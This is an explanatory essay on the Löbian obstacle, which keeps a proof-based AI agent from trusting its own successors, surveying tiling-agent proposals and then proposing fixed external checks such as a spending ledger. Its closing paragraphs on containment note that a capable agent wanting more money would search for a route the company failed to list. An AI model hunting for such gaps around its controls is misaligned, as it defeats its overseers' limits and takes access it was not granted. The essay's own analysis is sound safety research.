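An AI that builds its own successor has to verify a system that is usually more capable than itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The agent can't predict what those versions will do, so it has to prove something general about how they choose.

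Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove from a set of axioms $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Approving it looks easy, because the successor will have a proof in $T$ that whatever action $b$ it takes is safe, and so $b$ must be safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust in this sense, as a formal proof that a successor's conclusions will be true. But to complete the argument, the agent has to prove in $T$ that, for every action $b$,

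$$\Box_T\,\text{safe}(b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{safe}(b),$$

where $\Box_T$ means "$T$ proves that".

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a system like $T$ can prove a statement of the form $\Box_T P \rightarrow P$ only if it already proves $P$. His proof uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$". Suppose $T$ proves $\Box_T P \rightarrow P$. We can then argue as follows, using only steps that are also available inside $T$:

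1. If $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$. Together, these give a proof of $P$ in $T$.
2. Since $\Box_T P \rightarrow P$, it follows that $P$ is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$. But this is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$.
4. $T$ therefore also proves that it proves $L$, and from this and $L$ it proves $P$.

So the agent could approve its successor this way only if $T$ proved every action safe, including the disastrous ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, call this the Löbian obstacle. It is more serious than the familiar problem that some safe programs have no proof of safety, because the agent can't even use this argument to approve an exact copy of itself. The obstacle also applies to real, finite computers, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length.

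The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent using $T_{100}$ can trust a successor using $T_{99}$, which can trust one using $T_{98}$, and so on. After 100 generations, the agent uses $T_0$ and has no weaker system on the list for its successor. Each successor may be faster than the one before, but it can justify fewer actions.

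One proposal for avoiding this decline, parametric polymorphism, replaces the numbered systems with a single system and an unspecified number $\kappa$, which goes down by one with each generation. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind can always *tile*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's term for approving successors very similar to itself, in a repeating pattern. But its guarantee holds only if $\kappa$ hasn't reached zero, and the agent can't prove that it hasn't.

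Some other schemes keep the same system in every generation but allow agents to put off a task forever. An agent proves that its successor will make sure an invoice gets paid, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever pays. This violates a liveness property, and no finite part of the record reveals the violation.

Another approach is to give up on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recount Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximize expected value. Under this approach, the property is no longer certain to survive. If each generation has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving it in the next, independently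 of the others, the chance that it survives 100 generations is about 90 percent.

### A gate that doesn't rely on the successor's reasoning

For some properties, nobody has to trust the successor's reasoning at all. If every payment has to pass through the ledger, which no successor can change, the agent only has to prove that, for every request $b$,

$$\text{check}(b) = \text{yes} \;\rightarrow\; \text{safe}(b).$$

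This resembles the formula that Löb's theorem blocks, but it concerns one fixed calculation, which compares an amount with the room left under a cap. It makes no claim about everything $T$ can prove, so an ordinary short proof is enough. The successor may use stronger axioms, guess, or reason in ways nobody understands. The same proof covers the successor's successors, and they don't have to reason in weaker and weaker systems.

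Engineers can upgrade a gate of this kind by proving the same theorem about the new code. A gate that admits any action with a proof of safety in $T_0$ is harder to upgrade. Every generation can use such a gate, but $T_0$ can't prove that even an exact copy of it would be safe, because that would again require proving in $T_0$ that $T_0$'s own proofs of safety are correct. Someone who accepts stronger axioms has to approve the replacement.

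Gumbau Mezquita objects that every method of containment, whether it filters actions, demands proofs, limits planning or isolates the system, gives up the system's freedom to modify itself, a limit on how long verification takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. A spending limit restricts self-modification only slightly, since the agent can rewrite everything about itself as long as it can't touch the ledger or gain other access to the money. But if the property is that the agent never manipulates anyone, almost anything it writes could matter, and no known small gate could check it.

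Since the ledger's proof covers every request the agent can make, a capable agent that wants more money has to look for another route. This helps the company, which can list its bank accounts, cards and signing powers but could never check every possible request. But the list has to be complete, because the agent needs to find only one route that is missing from it.
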